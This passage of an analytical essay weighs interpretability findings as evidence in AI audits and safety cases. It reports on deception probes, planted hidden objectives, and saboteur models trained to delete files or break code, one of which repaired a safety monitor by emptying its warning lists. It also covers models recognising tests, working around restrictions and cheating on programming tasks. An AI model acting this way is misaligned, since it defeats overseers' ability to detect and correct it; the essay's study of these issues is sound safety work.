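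von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated what such probes detect. In one test, they asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. Nearly all of the earlier probes scored below 0.5 on such cases, so they seem to have been tracking obedience to instructions rather than truth.

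The researchers also had models play characters with false beliefs, such as flat-earthers. One of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes scored 0.86 when only the false answers came with the character's instructions, but 0.44 when the true answers did too. Although it's debatable whether a character's false statement is a lie, the drop shows that the probe had relied partly on the instructions.

Researchers have made some progress. von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe on examples in which obeying the instructions meant giving a false answer, and it scored at least 0.90 in the role-play tests on all three models they studied. They expect that other misleading cues remain. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) restricted a probe to a few directions in the activations that seemed to represent deception in general. On reports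 about insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best result they could get by choosing directions, but on deliberate underperformance it closed only 25%.

The choice of test cases therefore matters more to an auditor than the threshold. A score of 0.95 on the kind of deception a probe was trained on is little evidence that it detects other kinds, and many current probes would fail if the verifier tested them on new kinds.

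### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can measure how often an audit works by planting a problem and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had teams investigate a model with a planted hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

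Seth and Sankarapu cite this as a success for interpretability tools. But the unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show whether access to the weights, the data or both made the difference. A team might find the objective by searching the data without understanding any mechanism. The game is better evidence for the value of wide access than for that of mechanistic interpretability.

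A later Anthropic experiment tested the company's own audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files or breaking code. They also prepared two harmless versions. An automated agent tested all five models and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who didn't know which models were which, then read the agent's reports and some of the transcripts it had scored as most concerning.

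Bowman correctly identified all five models within two hours. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. The automated agent's overall reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It had noticed incriminating behaviour in individual transcripts from the other two, but lost this evidence when summarising thousands of transcripts. In one transcript, a saboteur that was supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor got it running again by emptying the monitor's lists of warning signs.

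Treutlein and colleagues report using no tools that examine a model's internals, so this experiment doesn't show what such tools add. The auditors read transcripts and the models' written reasoning, and sometimes wrote the start of a reply for the model to continue. Seth and Sankarapu nevertheless list the audit among their examples of mechanistic evidence.

The researchers hadn't trained the saboteur models to hide, so the result provides little evidence about models that do hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle underperformance to be much harder to catch, and warn that a model might behave well whenever it recognises an audit. Success in three out of three cases is encouraging for obvious sabotage, but it shouldn't be taken as the detection rate for models that deceive carefully.

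### Immaturity, a causal veneer and access

Seth and Sankarapu discuss the objection that mechanistic interpretability is too immature for audits, as the poor results of sparse autoencoders suggest. They reply that this is why their pilot is voluntary, and that researchers can already produce narrow mechanistic evidence when a company cooperates. Their examples are weaker than they appear. The saboteur audit used no mechanistic evidence, the hidden-objective game didn't separate the effect of interpretability from that of access to data, and deception probes often fail on new kinds of lies. A voluntary pilot is still reasonable, since it would show how often independent verifiers can reproduce such findings.

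They give more weight to the objection that the pilot would make weak assurance look like causal explanation. A verifier might reproduce a probe result perfectly even though the probe has nothing to do with what keeps the model safe. They answer that agreement between the probe, the ablation and the before-and-after comparison is better evidence than any one of them. They add that if the pilot fails, regulators should narrow the claims they ask for.

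Agreement among the three tests helps only if they can fail independently. Suppose every harmful prompt in the test set names a dangerous chemical, and the model has learned to refuse whenever a prompt contains such a name. A probe could pass by detecting the names. Removing the components that respond to them would lower the refusal rate, and the link between the names and refusal would have arisen in safety training. All three tests would pass, yet the model might help someone who described the chemical without naming it. Because many mechanistic explanations are non-identifiable, a verifier would need to look for rival explanations as well as repeat the tests. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a developer could also train a model to produce a tidy probe result.

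Other critics think the main obstacle is lack of access to models. Seth and Sankarapu reply that voluntary access has so far produced mostly behavioural evidence, and that having the weights doesn't remove superposition. They are right, but the methods can't improve much as audit tools until outsiders can try them on the models that need auditing.

### What outside assessors can see now

Evaluators have gained more access during 2026. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. After the break-in at Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate seven agreed questions. The researchers couldn't query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues.

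In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access", as its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it. The team's six members work with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require some redactions. It also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

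An evaluator with employee-like access could read internal documents and use internal tools without being able to record or change a model's activations, so employee-like access isn't necessarily white-box access.

Redactions have already affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust but can't check the conclusions themselves.

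In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception, so the pilot audits behavioural evaluations rather than mechanisms.

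OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. This question is close to the claims of absence that Seth and Sankarapu consider hardest to verify. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) at least allow Apollo to explain those limits publicly.

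## Mechanistic findings as evidence in safety cases

An auditor can confirm that a finding about the file-deleting agent is true and repeatable. The reviewer of a safety case must also decide how far the finding supports the top-level claim that the agent will not destroy records the company needs.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case needs arguments as well as claims and evidence. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim, or from smaller claims to a larger one.

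Suppose researchers find a feature inside an AI agent that is active when a folder is in use. In a dummy file store, the agent keeps such folders, but it deletes them when the researchers suppress the feature. This supports only the claim that the agent's decisions about the test folders depend on the feature. Three more things must be true to conclude that the agent will keep the folders a company is using. The feature must respond to the company's folders as it did to the dummy ones. No other pathway in the network can trigger a deletion while the feature is active. The company must also be running the version of the agent that the researchers studied.

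If a reviewer gives each of these a probability of 90% and treats them as independent, the probability that all three hold is $0.9^3$, or about 73%. The argument therefore has roughly a one in four chance of failing, even though nobody disputes the finding. A compact proof could cover some of these steps for every possible input, but nobody can yet write one for a model of this size.

A mechanistic finding can also support another piece of evidence instead of a claim about the agent. The tests in the dummy file store are weak evidence if the agent behaves differently whenever it recognises a dummy. Measurements of its activations might show that it rarely recognises one. That would give the reviewer a reason to trust the tests, though it wouldn't show that the agent is safe. In Anthropic's published documents, internal evidence has been most useful for supporting other evidence in this way.

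### What a clean result is worth

The earlier calculation for an agent that might have a hidden objective assumed that the tests never raise false alarms. To allow for them, let $p$ be the probability of a hidden objective before testing, $d$ the share of real cases that a detector catches, and $a$ the share of harmless models on which it raises a false alarm. If the detector finds nothing, the probability that the model has a hidden objective anyway is

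$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-a)}.$$

Take $p = 5\%$ and $a = 1\%$. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones for a commercial model.

| Share of real cases the detector catches | Probability of a hidden objective after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 5.0% |

In the last row, the detector raises an alarm equally often for models with and without a hidden objective, so a clean result is no evidence that a model lacks one. The false alarm rate has little effect on the probability of a hidden objective after a clean result. In the first row, raising the rate from 1% to 20% leaves that probability at about 0.3%. The rate matters much more after an alarm, when the same increase lowers the probability from 83% to 20%.

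Developers estimate the detection rate on test models with planted problems, but the model under review may be more capable, and nobody trained it to have a known kind of problem. If a reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the 95% detection rate carries over to the real model and a 30% chance that it falls to 1%, the average detection rate is about 67%. A clean result then leaves a 1.7% probability that the model has a problem. Improving the detector to catch the problem in every test model would lower this probability only to 1.6%. Raising the reviewer's confidence that the rate carries over from 70% to 90% would instead lower it to 0.8%.

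Small trials add to the uncertainty. A method that catches only 37% of such models would still catch three out of three in about one trial in twenty.

A second detector helps if it fails for different reasons. Suppose two detectors each catch half of the real cases, and neither flags a particular model. The probability that the model is a real case falls to 1.3% if the detectors' failures are independent, but stays at about 2.6% if they miss the same models. The best argument for including internal evidence in a safety case is that it may fail for different reasons than behavioural evidence. A model that recognises a test might control what it writes, and perhaps has less control over its activations. But both kinds of evidence can still fail together. If an objective only becomes active in real use, it won't appear in the model's answers or activations during a test.

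### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Anthropic's risk reports are structured like safety cases, with a main claim, supporting claims and evidence. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy. They define sabotage as harmful actions, such as tampering with safety research, that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

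In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not completely negligible. It argued that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide what it had done, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The third claim rested on more than a dozen behavioural tests and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model. Anthropic did not use tools that examine the model's internals "in any significant way", though it expected them to give firmer assurance later against models that deliberately undermine tests.

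METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. METR was less impressed by the trials on test models, because the planted behaviours were so broad and easy to trigger that catching them was unsurprising. It was unsure whether Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated misalignment, and thought the trials provided little evidence either way. It also thought that the model might recognise a test, or hide a misaligned goal, without writing any reasoning about it.

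During the review, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning, so the finding weakened a source of evidence the case relied on.

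By early 2026, Anthropic was using internal evidence. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 again rated the risk very low but not negligible. The report's first three claims concern coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals the model would pursue across a wide range of situations. These claims correspond closely to the three quantities in the calculation above. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* gave a verdict on each claim.

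| Quantity | Claim by Anthropic | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before testing | 1. Current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals | Agree |
| A clean result | 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree |
| Detection rate | 3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain |

The second claim draws on interpretability investigations as well as simulated scenarios, monitoring of early use and external testing. A reviewer can accept it without concluding that the model has no dangerous goals, because it covers only what a search found. The third claim moves from finding no such goals to concluding that there are probably none, and METR didn't think the combined evidence strongly supported that conclusion.

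Interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks examining Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers it "likely, though not certain" that they would have caught misaligned goals active in many contexts. It does not think they would have caught misalignment that appears only in contexts they didn't study. Anthropic states that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive judgement from them. It compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out that a person is being deceptive.

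Much of the evidence for the detection rate comes from trials on weaker models.

- The auditing game with the hidden objective used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. This was the only trial in which Anthropic worked extensively to make the problem hard to discover.
- An automated auditor identified 7 out of 10 odd behaviours that Anthropic had induced in Claude Sonnet 3.5 through written instructions. One of the three it missed was a form of deliberately poor research work, which is relevant to sabotage.
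- The auditor rated four misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 as worse than their harmless counterparts. A brief human review found serious deception in all four, but also some concerning behaviour in the counterparts, which Anthropic attributes to how it trained them.
- A person working with an automated auditor picked out the three saboteurs in the blind test on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't fully repeated these trials with test models based on its most capable systems, which would be the most likely to evade detection. The trials therefore show a fairly good detection rate for weaker models, but it is unclear how far that result extends to the most capable ones.

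The internal evidence probably had little effect on the final rating. Anthropic had reached much the same rating for Opus 4 with almost no such evidence. Opus 4.6 was more capable, so keeping the rating may have required better evidence, but METR discusses interpretability only where it quotes the second claim, and none of its disagreements depends on a mechanistic finding. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer deciding before release doesn't have.

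Anthropic describes eight pathways to catastrophe and rates the protections against each, and the case depends on the alignment assessment more for some pathways than for others. In one, the model quietly does poor work across a lot of safety research. Monitoring protects only weakly against this because poor work looks like ordinary failure, so the case depends mainly on the model having no inclination to do it. METR considered the case weaker for this pathway and two others (poisoning future models' training data and sabotaging government decisions) because the assessment wasn't sensitive enough to rule out such an inclination.

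METR's main worry was that the model could recognise artificial scenarios and behave differently in them. It also listed misbehaviour that the assessment had missed or not explained. For example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of METR's runs on one set of long programming tasks. METR recommended measuring how often the model recognises tests and how this affects its behaviour. It also recommended reserving some assessment methods and never using them to guide training, so that good results on them would not just reflect fixes aimed at those tests.

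### Recognition of tests in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published measurements of this kind in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document reporting the developer's tests of the model. According to the *System Card* (2026), the model "privately considers the possibility that it's being tested" in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests.

This figure comes from an activation verbaliser, a model that Anthropic trained to turn another model's activations into short English descriptions. The researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario openly mentioned evaluation. They then applied the verbaliser to activations recorded just before each of the evaluated model's replies, and counted a case if the description mentioned a test but the evaluated model's own text didn't. They found at least one such case in 28.7% of the separate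 conversations.

The share is much lower when replies are counted individually. About 7.6% of replies in the tests showed some recognition of a test, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In a sample of about 2,700 replies from Anthropic's own everyday use of the model, the figure was roughly 0.3%. The fair comparison for that 0.3% is therefore the 7.6% from testing rather than the 29%.

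Anthropic considers the average rate low enough that, together with its other evidence, it has a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model's behaviour. But recognition was especially common in scenarios about shutdown, about agents with a lot of freedom in high-stakes situations, and about the discovery of wrongdoing, which is where a safety case most needs trustworthy tests. Anthropic found no obvious difference between the model's alignment scores in these scenarios and in others, which is somewhat reassuring.

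The verbaliser is not a mechanistic method, and Anthropic warns that it can invent details. The researchers also built a probe for recognising tests, but its results agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's. Some of the 29% may therefore be wrong, and the verbaliser may have missed other cases.

A second experiment is closer to mechanistic evidence because the researchers intervened on the model. They found directions in its activations associated with being tested, monitored or observed, and weakened them during the behavioural tests. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with the directions weakened, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without intervention.

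This addresses METR's concern more directly than the 29% figure does. A reviewer wants to know how the model would behave if it treated the test as real. The experiment answers this only approximately, because the researchers used an early version of the model and because weakening three directions leaves any other trace of the test in place. They also derived these directions in much the same way as the probe that agreed poorly with the verbaliser.

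The system card also reports that when early versions of the model broke rules or took reckless actions, features associated with rule-breaking, security risks or concealment were often active, even if the written reasoning gave no clear sign of them. Such features are easy to over-interpret. In one case, features for secrecy and policy violations were active while the model worked around a restriction, but the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model treated its workaround as legitimate. The features could show that the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong.

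In another case, the verbaliser repeatedly described reasoning about how a grader would score the work that didn't appear in the model's text. The sparse autoencoder found no feature for this reasoning. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbaliser and suspects that the autoencoder was too limited to have learned one. This is a sensible way to treat a possible warning, but it also means that a reviewer shouldn't treat the absence of a deception feature as strong evidence that a model isn't deceptive, since the autoencoder may have been too limited to learn that feature too.

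Anthropic's experience with early versions of the model also shows that a true absence claim can leave other risks open. Before allowing staff to use the model as an agent, the company tested it for 24 hours and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. A few dozen significant incidents followed during internal use, nearly all with early versions. Anthropic is fairly confident that these were reckless attempts to complete assigned tasks and did not serve a hidden goal. If so, the absence claim was correct despite the incidents. The file-deleting agent could likewise destroy customer records just by trying too hard to free up disk space.

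In its separate risk report, Anthropic says Mythos Preview appears to be the best-aligned model it had released. It also says the model is much more capable than earlier ones and works more autonomously. The system card rates the overall risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for previous models.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers newer models, including Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

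The case now has eight claims, none of which is about a mechanism inside the model. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. Anthropic gives four grounds for it: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the way it trained these particular models, and the alignment assessment. Only the assessment tests the finished models. The other three mostly help estimate the probability before testing, so the conclusion depends less on the detector and more on new models resembling old ones.

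Anthropic makes a separate claim about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and claims only that its expected harm is low. Anthropic had already acknowledged a matching weakness in its interpretability work on Opus 4.6. It lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that they may be better at acting covertly.

Outside review of this part of the case was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. Reviewers in this position can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence as Anthropic describes it, but they can't repeat a measurement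 of the model's activations or look for a rival explanation of it.

### Whether interpretability can reliably find deception

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that interpretability won't be a highly reliable way to detect deception. Interpretability methods make errors, and researchers can't tell whether the methods fail to capture something important in the network. Not finding deception is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Nanda doesn't think testing a model from the outside will be highly reliable either. He recommends treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

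Nanda's argument implies that nobody can justify a value of $d$ close to 1 for an advanced model. The Mythos Preview findings support this. Two methods for reading activations disagreed about whether the model recognised tests, and an autoencoder seems to have missed reasoning that the verbaliser picked up.

Others expect more. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. There are reasons for optimism even if that goal is missed. The same Mythos Preview measurements picked up a good deal that the model's text did not contain, so internal methods can find things that a person reading transcripts would miss. Work in 2026 on the readability of single neurons may also reduce the part of the network that current tools leave out.

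Even a mediocre detector can strengthen a safety case. Suppose behavioural tests catch half of all hidden objectives, and an internal method catches 40% of those the tests miss. If the prior probability of a hidden objective is 5% and each method has a 1% false alarm rate, clean results from both lower that probability to about 1.6%, compared with 2.6% from the tests alone. This reduction is useful, but it falls far short of the near-certainty people may expect when they hear that researchers have looked inside the model.

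Nanda's view seems the better guide for now, because no published trial gives a detection rate for a model as capable as the newest ones. Better trials could change this. Developers would need to plant hard-to-find problems in their strongest models and have people who don't know what was planted use the internal methods both with and without behavioural evidence. The difference in results would show what the internal evidence adds, which the auditing game with the hidden objective couldn't show.

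### Criticism from safety engineering

OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company describes a process in which a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and from there to release. A safety case can rest entirely on behavioural tests and outside safeguards, so adopting the format doesn't commit a developer to examining its models' internals.

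Some specialists in safety assurance doubt that AI developers are using safety cases well. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that the AI alignment community's work on safety cases has significant limitations, even where it draws explicitly on older industries. They want these cases to be based more firmly on those industries' methods.

Engineers in those industries usually begin with hazards, the ways the whole system could cause harm, and then work out what could contribute to each. For the file-deleting agent, the hazard is the permanent loss of records the company needs. This happens only if the agent deletes a folder that is still in use and the backup also fails. If the agent makes that mistake in one task out of 1,000 and the backup fails one time in 100, the company loses records in about one task out of 100,000. Halving either rate halves the risk, and testing a backup is much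 easier than interpreting a network.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the agent's permissions also let it delete backups, a single mistaken judgement that a folder is obsolete could destroy both copies. The company could try to show from the agent's activations that it won't make this mistake, or it could take away the agent's access to the backups.

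## When a model certified as explainable is taken to be understood

A company buying a loan-scoring model is unlikely to read a safety case. It may look for a certificate instead, and if the certificate contains the word "explainable", the company may conclude that somebody knows how the model works.

### What a certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system for AI, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. An assessor might check that the lender has a procedure for explaining refusals and follows it. The certificate gives a customer some evidence of how carefully the lender works, but it doesn't certify the scorer. The lender could replace the scorer with a completely different network and keep the certificate, provided it followed its own procedure for such changes.

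TS 6254 provides guidance and sets no requirements for a product to pass. BSI, the UK's national standards body, also describes it as guidance, but presents it under the name "Making AI Systems Decision-Making Transparent". A hurried buyer could take that name as a promise that any product citing the specification makes decisions transparently.

A private body could still write its own criteria and certify products against them. Suppose one does so using the definition in TS 6254. It gives 50 refused applicants their letters and asks each why the lender refused them. 45 correctly repeat the reason in the letter, which is above the 80% pass mark, so the body certifies the scorer as explainable to applicants. But in 12 of the 50 cases, the postcode decided the refusal and the letter mentioned only debts. The test can't detect this because it measures only whether people understood their letters.

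Buyers may take a certificate of explainability to mean that the model is understood. This risk is inferred from the definitions and from experiments on how people read explanations, not from documented cases.

### From a certificate to a prediction

The mistaken inference runs through four statements:

1. An assessor has certified the scorer as explainable.
2. So people know the reasons for its behaviour.
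3. So people know its internal process.
4. So people can predict what it will do in new situations.

A model can be certified as explainable without being understood. In the 12 postcode cases, the applicants learned a justification, which the draft of TS 6254 accepts as a reason, but perhaps nobody knows the rationale. The certificate also covers only one audience.

Suppose a stricter certifier had rerun the scorer with different postcodes and debts to ensure that every letter named the factors that decided the case. People would then know the reasons in a fairly strong sense, but they still wouldn't know how the scorer computed the decision. As the toy network and its rebuilt version showed, two networks can make the same decision in every case and compute it differently.

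The step from process to prediction is the most tempting because someone who knew a model's complete process could work out its output for any input. But people who say they know a model's process usually know only part of it, for the inputs somebody has studied. Someone who knows how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 knows little about how it would add two twelve-digit numbers. The file-deleting agent's behavior in new situations also depends on things outside the network, such as which tools the company connects and what its staff write in their folders.

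Predicting a model's decisions also doesn't require knowing how it makes them. The minimum-income rule predicts every decision of the toy network, even though it includes nothing about the network's two units. A buyer who cares mostly about predictability should therefore ask for direct evidence that the model is predictable.

Inferring that a model is understood because it is certified as explainable works for small models that people can read. A buyer who can do the arithmetic knows the toy network's reasons, process and decision for any applicant. This exception depends on the size of the model and on the reader. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) uses decision trees of different sizes to illustrate the difference between transparency and explainability. A person may be able to inspect every branch of a very large tree and still not understand how it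 decides overall. Even with a small model, the buyer would need to know about any software around it.

### How readers overestimate what they know

People overestimate how well they understand things much simpler than neural networks. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

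One likely cause is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it does it. Sokol and Flach give the example of a light switch. Most people know that flipping it turns on the bulb, which is enough to use it, but they can know this without understanding the circuit.

Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested this explanation with 329 students, who rated how well they understood 41 everyday devices. Half saw pictures of the whole device and half saw its parts. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed parts, and the whole device got the higher rating in 40 of the 41 cases. The study measured confidence rather than knowledge, so it doesn't show which group judged its own understanding more accurately. But it suggests that people claim less understanding when something reminds them that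 there is a mechanism, and a certificate that says only "explainable" contains no such reminder.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the illusion in people without technical training who were reading SHAP values. They showed each participant a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of the default risk for each. Colours showed how much each entry had raised or lowered the estimate. Participants explored the spreadsheet, wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and then saw their results. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

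| | With a moderator | Alone, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 107 |
| Rating after exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Rating after writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Rating after the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Rating after seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct answers out of 8 | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Guessing would have produced about 1.9 correct answers, since six questions had five options and two had three. The last of these ratings was lower than the first for 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the online group.

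The online group's ratings hardly changed until they saw their results, so the drop may be an ordinary reaction to a bad score. Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so the study also can't show whether the explanations helped. It does show that self-rated understanding is a poor measure. A certifier who asked the online participants how well they understood the model would have got an average rating of 4.75 out of 7, but the same people then answered a third of the questions correctly.

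Professionals make similar mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Each used either SHAP or a type of model whose parts people can plot and read directly. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. In one, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only 4 of the 11 noticed. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

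On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the 6 problems, yet rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant trusted SHAP partly because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right". A certificate would presumably encourage the same reasoning.

Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists and showed some of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, which suggests that a chart alone didn't satisfy them. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants leaned towards calling the model ready for use.

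The tools have changed since 2020, but Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) still describe their effectiveness in practice as limited, despite a lot of work on their design.

An explanation may not need to contain information to increase trust. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations, and ten got empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details because the algorithm required them. The other ten got longer explanations that mentioned calories and nutritional values.

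Two of the ten people given no explanations said they trusted the algorithm, compared with nine of the ten given empty explanations and all ten given longer ones. Eight people with empty explanations felt they had understood how the app processed the data, but only six with the longer explanations did. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. The app was a mock-up with no working algorithm, so even the longer explanations described a process that didn't exist. Groups of ten are too small for firm conclusions, and a loan applicant might have more at stake than someone choosing lunch. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat trust as a sign that an explanation works.

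None of these experiments tested whether a certificate has an effect of its own, but some indirect evidence suggests it could. Zemla and Corral cite research in which people rated their understanding of a phenomenon higher after hearing that scientists understood it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that belief in an authority could enlarge the illusion of explanatory depth. Researchers could easily test the effect of a certificate directly by giving two groups the same refusal letters, showing only one group a certificate, and comparing how well each group expects to predict the scorer with how well it does.

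### Annex C and the audit expectation gap

ISO's March 2025 draft of TS 6254 covers some of these problems in Annex C, on concerns and limitations. The annex's headings include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, misinterpretation, considerations for trust, and "Abhor a vacuum", which presumably refers to people's habit of filling gaps in what they know. Another heading concerns how persuasive explanations affect readers with different levels of expertise. But the annex is informative, which in ISO's documents means that it sets no requirements, so a provider can say it followed TS 6254 without checking whether its explanations persuade people of too much.

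Accounting scholars call a similar problem the audit expectation gap. Seth and Sankarapu describe it as the difference between what auditors can verify and what users of financial statements expect. For example, an investor may take a clean audit opinion to mean that a company won't go bankrupt, although the auditor only examined its accounts.

Seth and Sankarapu's "audit gap" is about evaluators' access, and it could exist even if everyone read every report correctly. A misread explainability certificate is closer to the accounting problem, because the assessor may have done exactly the work the certificate describes while readers still expect more.

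Seth and Sankarapu point out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, sets no threshold for how faithful an explanation must be. They think maps that highlight parts of an input could technically satisfy the article. A buyer who learns that a product complies with Article 14 may therefore wrongly assume that somebody has measured how accurate its explanations are.

### Partial findings read as proof of safety

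People can also make the reverse mistake of treating a true finding about part of a network as proof that the whole network is safe. Barez and colleagues think this false confidence may be the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. In one example, researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and report finding no deception circuit, although one could be in the other 70%.

Suppose the researchers initially give a 5% probability that such a circuit exists, and think it is equally likely to be anywhere in the network. Suppose also that their search finds everything in the part it covers and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability is

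$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.70}{0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95} \approx 0.036.$$

Even a perfect search of 30% of the network therefore reduces the probability only from 5% to 3.6%. The reduction is smaller if dangerous circuits tend to be in the parts that are hardest to examine. It is also unclear how anyone would measure the percentage, which Barez and colleagues assume for the example.

Examining a model's most suspicious features helps only if researchers can recognise them. Barez and colleagues imagine a safety team that examines the 1,000 autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that contributes to deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. But a feature with a harmless-sounding label could also contribute to deception, and the team would have skipped it.

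Many searches also examine a substitute for the model, such as a transcoder, which may compute its output differently from the original. Barez and colleagues conclude that finding no deception circuit in the substitute doesn't show that the original has none. Researchers can test hypotheses in the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did, but this helps less with a mechanism that nobody has found.

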